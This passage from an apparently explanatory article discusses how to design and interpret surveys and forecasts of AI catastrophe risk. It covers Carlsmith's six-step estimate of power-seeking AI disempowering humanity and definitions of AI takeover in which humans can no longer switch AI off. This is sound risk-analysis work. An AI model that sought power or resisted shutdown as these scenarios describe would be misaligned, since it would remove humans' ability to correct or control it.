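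Two surveys can word a question identically and still not be comparable. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the broad question. Their median estimate was 10%, higher than the AI researchers' 5%, but their mean was 10.2%, lower than the researchers' 16.2%. Kauk also asked the models to choose the most likely cause of a catastrophe from a list with examples. The models therefore had several possible causes to draw on when they gave their probabilities, whereas the researchers had no such list when they gave theirs.

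The AI survey cannot be used to rank the causes of AI catastrophe, because it gives a probability for only one cause, and naming that cause apparently raised the answers. Rankings are more trustworthy when the same people estimate several risks side by side, because whatever inflates one estimate may inflate the others too. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites two estimates of human extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus put it at 5%, with about 3 percentage points from AI, while the philosopher Toby Ord put it at about 17%, with about 10 percentage points from AI. The totals differ by a factor of more than three, but AI accounts for about 60% of both. In the 2026 expert panel, however, AI's share depended on the pace of AI progress. The median expert attributed 67% of the risk of global catastrophe to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

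Quoting a single percentage is much harder to defend. Scientific American described headlines that said researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Such headlines present a median as a shared opinion and leave out disempowerment. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of researchers' answers to the broad question ran from 0% to 70%. It is more accurate to report that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction.

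When language models repeat a widely quoted figure, the repetition can also look like confirmation. The models' answers agreed with one another far more than the researchers' did, but 18% of the models' explanations mentioned sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. Their agreement on 10% should not count as further evidence that the risk is that large.

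Calculating expected losses makes the greatest demands on the figures, because an error in the probability carries straight through to the result. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a policy would reduce its probability by a tenth. The policy is worth its cost if

probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > cost

A policy that costs $1 billion passes if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01%. Every mean and median from the AI survey is far above that, although the graduates' answer of 1 in 30 million in the odds format is far below it. A policy that costs $1.5 trillion needs a probability above 15%, so the result depends on which question or average is used. It passes with the broad question's mean of 16.2% but fails with the 100-year mean of 14.4% or the median of 5%.

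Calculating the threshold first at least shows whether the disagreement matters. *The Economics of p(doom)* takes a similar approach to the question of how high a probability of catastrophe society should tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. The approach fails if extinction counts as an infinite loss, because any probability above zero then justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

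The one-tenth reduction in the example is also a guess. The AI survey included no question about how much any policy would change the risk, and a cost-benefit calculation requires both that number and the probability of catastrophe.

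## How to design questions about AI catastrophe

Surveyors can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent by asking that person about both AI catastrophe as a whole and the specific scenarios it includes. A survey that asks each person only one question can't show this.

### The whole and its parts

Researchers can ask respondents for separate probabilities of AI catastrophe in general and of catastrophe through loss of control. They can instead ask for the overall probability and then for the share due to each cause. Someone who answers 8% and attributes 60% of it to loss of control has given that cause a probability of 0.6 × 8% = 4.8%. No share can exceed 100%, so answers in the second format always obey monotonicity, which requires that no cause be more probable than catastrophe overall.

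The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel nested questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause and of one directly caused by AI. For both questions, the institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, as in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Panel members answered for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

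| Median expert probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Ratio | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |

The median probability given for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15% with rapid progress. The institute also calculated the share of the total that each person attributed to AI, then took the median of those shares. Doing it in this order can change the result. Suppose three experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 9%, and the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 10%, 4% and 10%. Their AI shares are 10%, 50% and 90%, with a median of 50%. Dividing the median for AI (2%) by the median for any cause (10%) would give only 20%.

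The median share of the total risk attributed to AI was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress, which allows a rough check on the panel's answers. With rapid progress, subtracting the 10% AI risk from the 15% total leaves 5% for other causes. With slow progress, an AI risk of 2% that makes up 30% of the total implies a total of 6.7%, which leaves 4.7% for other causes. The experts therefore seem to think the risk from other causes is about the same in both scenarios. That is sensible, although medians don't have to add up this neatly.

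Asking about scenarios also separates beliefs about how fast AI will improve from beliefs about how dangerous it is. Suppose, for simplicity, that progress will be either slow or rapid, and that two people both put the probability of catastrophe at 2% if it is slow and 10% if it is rapid. One thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, so their overall probability should be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. The other thinks it has an 80% chance, so theirs should be 8.4%. A survey that asked only for the overall figure would make them seem to disagree about the danger.

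None of this makes the answers accurate. If a person's 8% for the whole is a guess, so is the 4.8% they attribute to loss of control. People who see several questions together may also adjust their later answers to fit the first, even if the first was poor. The share format also hides conjunction errors, because it prevents people from giving a part a higher probability than the whole. A researcher who would have given loss of control 10% on its own, but has just given AI catastrophe 5%, can attribute at most 5% to loss of control, and the surveyor never learns about the conflict. Separate probabilities are therefore better for studying errors, and shares are better for collecting usable estimates once the errors are understood.

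Long sets of related questions can also annoy people or influence them. One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalled finding it tedious to reword the same general scepticism for about 60 possible causes of extinction, and thought the exercise was a bit like a push poll, a survey meant to change opinions. Asking about a few causes and the total risk is probably enough for most purposes.

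Leaving out a question about the total risk is worse. In a study announced by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes if nobody acts to reduce them over the next five years. If 18 risks of exactly 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18 = 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. Nobody can work out the experts' view of the total risk from their separate estimates.

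### Defining the catastrophe and its cause

Nested questions work only if the outcome stays the same while the cause changes. A survey could describe the outcome once, without naming a cause, and then ask how likely it is to happen from any cause, because of AI, and because people lose control of AI. The last question needs careful wording, since some respondents may have read the original control question as assuming that people can't control AI. The wording "People lose control of advanced AI systems, and this leads to the outcome above" makes clear that both events must happen.

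Extinction is easy to define, but disempowerment is much harder. For extinction, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, used the tournament's limit of 5,000 people and added that AI must be a proximate cause. In another project, the same institute counted a catastrophe as existential if humanity died out or suffered an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A reader pointed out that this definition would exclude a permanent AI takeover in which AI systems killed billions of people and kept nearly all resources, but left the survivors enough to flourish in large numbers. The population and the economy would both stay above the limits.

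A better definition would describe what people can no longer do. For example, disempowerment could mean that AI systems control most of the world's resources and humans have permanently lost the ability to switch them off or change their goals. Surveyors should ask about this outcome separately from extinction and specify that some humans survive. The two outcomes then cannot both happen, so their probabilities add up to the probability that one or the other happens, and surveyors would notice if a change in wording shifted people's attention between them.

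A precise, narrow definition of catastrophe can leave out futures that matter. Joe Carlsmith warned about this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Adding a short question about comparably bad outcomes outside the definition would show how much it leaves out.

Definitions that join several thresholds with "or" need particular care, because the easiest threshold to reach can account for most of the probability. The University of Queensland study defined an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, so one very destructive hurricane can meet this definition through financial losses alone. The study's figures can't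 be compared with estimates of the chance of extinction, or even with the expert panel's estimates of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies.

The question should also define what counts as a catastrophe caused by AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panel members who attributed a large share of catastrophic risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a smaller share to AI considered the other dangers substantial in their own right. Some of this disagreement may be about what counts as a cause. If a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, or a faulty AI warning system starts a nuclear war, one person may blame AI and another may blame terrorism or nuclear weapons. Two or three examples of what counts would remove much of the ambiguity, though vivid examples could also raise the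 estimates. Researchers could measure that effect by giving the examples to only half of the respondents.

Any list of causes should include "other causes", both for AI catastrophes and for catastrophes in general. Otherwise people have to assign all the risk to the named causes. Even with this category, they may give it too little, as people did with "all other problems" on the fault tree for a car, and they may lean towards giving every category an equal share. Surveyors can measure both effects by showing some people a long list and others a short one. The list is affecting the answers if, for example, misuse of AI gets 20% of the risk when it is listed separately, but "other causes" grows by only 5 points when it is not.

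### Scales for very small probabilities

Percentages leave little room for people who think catastrophe is very unlikely. The odds format, which moved college graduates' estimate from 2% to 1 in 30 million, is awkward for people who think catastrophe is likely. A logarithmic scale gives equal space to equal ratios, so the gap between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 is as wide as the gap between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. But it squeezes everything from 10% to 100% into the last step, and about half of AI researchers answer in that range.

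Survey designers can solve this by spacing the scale so that equal distances multiply the odds, p / (1 − p), by equal amounts, where p is the probability of the event. Moving from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, and moving from 50% to 90% multiplies them by 9, so the two moves take up similar amounts of space. The scale has as much detail near 100% as near zero.

The ends of the scale may still influence people's answers. If the scale runs down to 1 in 10 million, respondents may assume that such low answers are normal, just as some of the graduates seem to have treated a list of rare events as the range of sensible answers. Researchers should therefore randomly assign respondents to scales with different lower ends. People who firmly believe the probability is 3% will give that answer on either scale, so a large difference between the groups would show that many people have no firm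 belief.

Asking people to compare risks avoids the need for a scale. Morris explains in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once a question draws attention to them. The institute has considered naming a familiar risk, such as being struck by lightning, and asking whether the risk of catastrophe is higher or lower. A computer could then choose the next comparison based on the answer. Three comparisons can sort people's estimates into eight ranges, from below 1 in 10 million to above 1 in 10, with each boundary ten times the last. Because the first comparison may act as an anchor, it should vary at random.

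Nobody can check these methods against the true probability of human extinction. Morris therefore proposes testing forecasters in simulated worlds, where researchers know the true probabilities, and checking whether the forecasters' judgments about tiny risks contradict one another. If the tests show that forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, a cautious government might treat every estimate of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%.

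For some dangers, forecasters can start from history. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, counted four new pandemics in the past hundred years that killed more than a million people, which gives a 1 − (1 − 4/100)^10 = 33.5% chance of at least one such pandemic in ten years. They then considered reasons to lower that estimate, such as better treatments, and reasons to raise it, such as people refusing restrictions after COVID. Even with this history, the estimate depends on how forecasters count pandemics. Pandemic deaths were above the group's threshold in 12 of the hundred years, and treating those as 12 separate events would give 72%.

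There is no record of AI causing extinction, so forecasters have to use the record of events they consider similar. Freitas-Groff (2023) did this and separated risks that build up over time from risks that come with a single event, such as an invention. Confusing the two can cause large errors, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to 39% over 50 years, while a 1% risk from one invention remains 1%. A survey that compares AI with lightning or asteroids should therefore state the time period for each risk.

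### Splitting the risk into steps

A forecaster can also break a catastrophe into a series of events that all have to happen, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith did this for an AI catastrophe by 2070. The table below lists his six steps in simplified form, along with the median answers, as of May 2023, of superforecasters who reviewed his report for the forecasting company Good Judgment.

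| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power against human wishes are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
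| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith described his numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high probabilities for the steps, their product ranged from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

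Splitting the question into steps shows where people disagree, which a single number can't do. The superforecasters' answers to the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their answers to the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They were more confident than he was that people will build dangerous systems, but also far more confident that people will stop them in time. The last step is largely a question of values. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, their answers to all six steps would have multiplied to 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

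Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this method is so misleading that nobody should use it. He calls it the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which multiply to about 2%. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put his chance of nomination at 74%.

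Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes people make when they estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps. They don't revise their views enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened. They treat steps as necessary when there are other routes to the same result. And they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by adding more steps. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, adds that arguments of this kind may be especially persuasive to readers who know about conjunction errors.

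Multiplying the separate probabilities of each step can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance. If AI is easy to control, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step has an 82% chance. If both happen, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 = 36.5%, almost three times as high.

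The avoidance of extreme probabilities doesn't always lower the result:

| Six steps with a true probability of | True product | If people say | Their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% each | 74% | 80% each | 26% |
| 30% each | 0.07% | 40% each | 0.4% |

Shifting each estimate towards 50% makes the catastrophe seem too unlikely when every step is likely, and too likely when every step is unlikely, here by a factor of more than five. Carlsmith's steps fall on both sides of 50%, so the errors would largely cancel out. If his reported estimates were his true beliefs shifted a tenth of the way towards 50%, the true beliefs would multiply to 5.6%, compared with the 5.1% he reported. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities is therefore a poor explanation for his low total, unless it was much stronger for the likely steps. Insufficient revision could still have lowered the total considerably.

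Defenders of the method reply that these are mistakes in applying it. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that people frozen after death would one day be revived. Kaufman answered that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps and had left out other routes because they were much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a participant in the tournaments that identified superforecasters recalled that the top forecasters used it all the time. But another commenter thought it was hard to avoid the first mistake even when trying. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well, so someone who learned that they had gone well would have to rethink nearly all the later steps.

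Carlsmith anticipated all three criticisms. He agreed that catastrophe could happen without all six of his steps, and would have added a percentage point or two for this. He also argued that using fewer steps, or none, can hide how many things have to go wrong. His shorter version had three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This agreement is weak support for the original figure, because he had tried to make the versions agree and admitted that he was used to thinking in six steps.

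Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the same three steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he recommended also breaking down humanity's survival into everything that has to go right for it. The two breakdowns can give very different answers. Someone who answers 50% to every step would estimate a 12.5% chance of catastrophe from three steps to catastrophe, but an 87.5% chance from three steps to survival. Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful but doubted that survival requires every item on such a list, since even a mediocre research community could solve the problem if it turned out to be easy.

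Surveyors can turn this advice into a test by asking one random group to estimate the probabilities of the steps to catastrophe, another those of the steps to survival, and a third the probability of catastrophe directly. If the three results are far apart, the answer depends heavily on the method. The superforecasters' review hints at such a gap. Their overall estimate for all six steps was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. But multiplying the medians for each step need not give the median for all six together, so the gap may come from combining different people's answers.

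People who split a risk into the same steps can still reach very different estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the chance that laboratory research on influenza causes a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it escapes, but they differ by a factor of more than ten million.

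In a conditional tree, the forecaster names an event that would change their estimate of the risk, estimates how likely that event is, and gives the probability of catastrophe both with and without it. Including both cases avoids treating any step as necessary for catastrophe. For example, someone might think there is a 20% chance that people will have to shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050. If their probability of extinction is 3% with such an event and 0.5% without it, their overall probability should be 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. They can check their direct estimate of extinction risk against this figure.

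McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters in this way and turned the events they named into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their views. On average, the questions that resolve by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites, though the size of the advantage is uncertain with only eight forecasters. The process also took a lot of work, so it suits a small panel much better than a survey of thousands of researchers.

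### Language models as forecasters and panel members

Researchers can test a language model's coherence far more thoroughly than a person's because they can ask it hundreds of related questions without boredom affecting the answers. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return on the next day would fall within various ranges. They then treated the answers as prices for bets and calculated the largest guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against the model, which is zero if the answers are coherent.

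In one case, a model gave a 40.0% chance to a small fall in a stock, 38.3% to a small rise, and 81.7% to either one. The first two add up to only 78.3%, so a gambler could bet on each of them separately and against the combination, and would make about 1.1 cents for every dollar staked whatever the stock did. The same method works for AI catastrophe. If someone says 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrower control question, a gambler could bet 50 cents on the broad event and 50 cents against the narrower one, and would be certain to make at least 2.5 cents.

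The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent, a factor of about 100. Accuracy varied much less, with average squared errors from 0.197 to 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence and accuracy differ, since a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

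They also tested different ways of asking the questions on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Its incoherence almost disappeared when it received all 14 questions about a stock in one request. Asking about pairs of events that were not nested made its answers less coherent than asking about each event alone, and so did adding irrelevant remarks, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. This supports asking about nested events together to get coherent estimates, but it doesn't show that the estimates become more accurate.

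Asking about several related events is different from asking for several guesses about the same event. Jhang (2026) tested both in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In the second approach, a model gave five estimates with weights and the researcher averaged them, which helped in some tests and hurt in others. The largest confirmed effect was a 10.7 percentage point increase in GPT-OSS-120B's error when it learned what had happened and then had to say how likely it was. The five-estimate format lowered the same error by 4.2 points in Claude Sonnet 5.5. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised three kinds of error by two to four points.

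Jhang also gave models descriptions of people. After describing a keen birdwatcher, for example, Jhang asked for the probability that he drives a truck and the probability that he both drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Four tests confirmed that judging the statements together, instead of in separate requests, lowered the probability of the combination relative to that of the single statement. The drop was 2.3 to 3.4 points, about the size of the reversal in the 2023 AI survey. Two of the four tests used the same model at different settings. The result also concerns averages, and Jhang did not confirm that models broke monotonicity (rated the combination as more probable than the single statement) less often.

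Language models could also replace human experts on a panel. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and revise. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of this method for existential risks, but a study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play the experts, each with a different background. To check accuracy, they asked the models to predict how well AI agents had done on cybersecurity tests. The two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But the ranges they gave were too narrow, containing the true value between 39% and 80% of the time across the tests.

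The models' estimates also agreed with those of human experts on most questions from three earlier studies of cyberattacks and sea levels. They differed most on forecasts for the distant future and on open-ended numbers, where the experts were also least certain. Forecasting AI catastrophe is more like answering these questions than like predicting scores on a cybersecurity test. The models could predict the test scores because they had information on how similar AI agents had performed. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, the predictions became almost worthless. There are no comparable results for human extinction, and the models were trained on the published surveys, so their estimates would add little independent evidence.

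Models may be more useful for finding faults in the questions. In the ransomware study, the models' answers to one question differed consistently from the experts'. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasons and found that the question was unclear about what to take as given. After they clarified it, the models' answers became consistent with the experts'. The control question may have the same flaw. A surveyor could put a draft to several models, look for different readings in their explanations, and rewrite it before any researcher sees it. The surveyor would still have to test the final version on people, who may misread it in ways that models don't.

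### An experiment to explain the reversal

An experiment could repeat the broad question, the control question and the 100-year question in their original wording. Every participant would first answer one of the three, chosen at random. Half would then stop, as in a between-subjects design. The other half would answer the remaining two in random order, each on its own page, which would allow a within-subjects comparison. Participants would not know in advance how many questions they would get, so the first answers from both halves could be combined.

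The number of people depends on the smallest difference the experiment should detect. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed for each question is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / difference²

The difference between the means in 2023 was 3.2 points, and the standard deviation of the answers to the two questions was about 24.5. The experiment would therefore need about 920 people for each question (2 × 7.84 × 600 / 10.24), or 2,760 in total. This is feasible, since 2,637 researchers answered these questions in 2023, but it would again require inviting nearly everyone who publishes at the main AI conferences.

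Having the same 1,380 people answer all three questions would make the comparisons much more precise, because each person's general level of worry affects all their answers and cancels out when those answers are compared. If a person's answers to two questions correlate at 0.9, detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes only about 92 people. The advantage is greatest for the 100-year question, where the time limit may correctly lower answers by just 0.9 points from the broad question. Answers to these two questions had a standard deviation of about 22.6, so detecting that drop would take about 10,000 people per question if a different group answered each one, but only about 1,000 people if the same group answered both.

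This half of the experiment would also show how many people give the control question a higher probability than the broad one. That share would have to be at least 4% to explain the gap in the share of answers at 10% or more. If it is exactly 4%, the experiment would estimate it to within about one percentage point.

After the third question, these participants would see all their answers on one page and could change any of them. The page should not mention monotonicity at first, because people may notice the problem themselves. Anyone who still gives the control question a higher probability than the broad question would then read that the broad question includes catastrophes through loss of control, and could revise or explain their answers one last time. The surveyors should keep every version of the answers, because the changes are as informative as the final numbers.

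| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| People raise their answer to the broad question | They had overlooked loss of control or given it too little weight |
| People lower their answer to the control question | A convincing story had led them to overestimate the narrower event |
| People keep the reversal and explain that they took loss of control as given | The wording of the control question is at fault |
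| First answers show the reversal, but almost nobody reverses when answering all three | People correct or avoid the error when they can compare the questions |
| First answers show no reversal | The earlier result was due to chance, or researchers' views have changed |

The order of the questions provides another test. If the control question reminds people of a danger they had overlooked, those who answer it first should give higher answers to the broad question than those who see the broad question first. Of the 460 people who start with the control question and continue, 230 would see the broad question next. Comparing them with the 920 who see the broad question first would reliably detect a difference of about five points, but could easily miss a smaller one. People may also raise their second answer to be consistent with their first, so the surveyors would need to read the explanations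 before deciding that people had remembered something new.

A fourth group of 920 respondents could answer a reworded control question that asks for the probability that people lose control of AI and this leads to a catastrophe. If the reversal appeared again with the original wording but not with the new wording, misreading would be the most likely cause.
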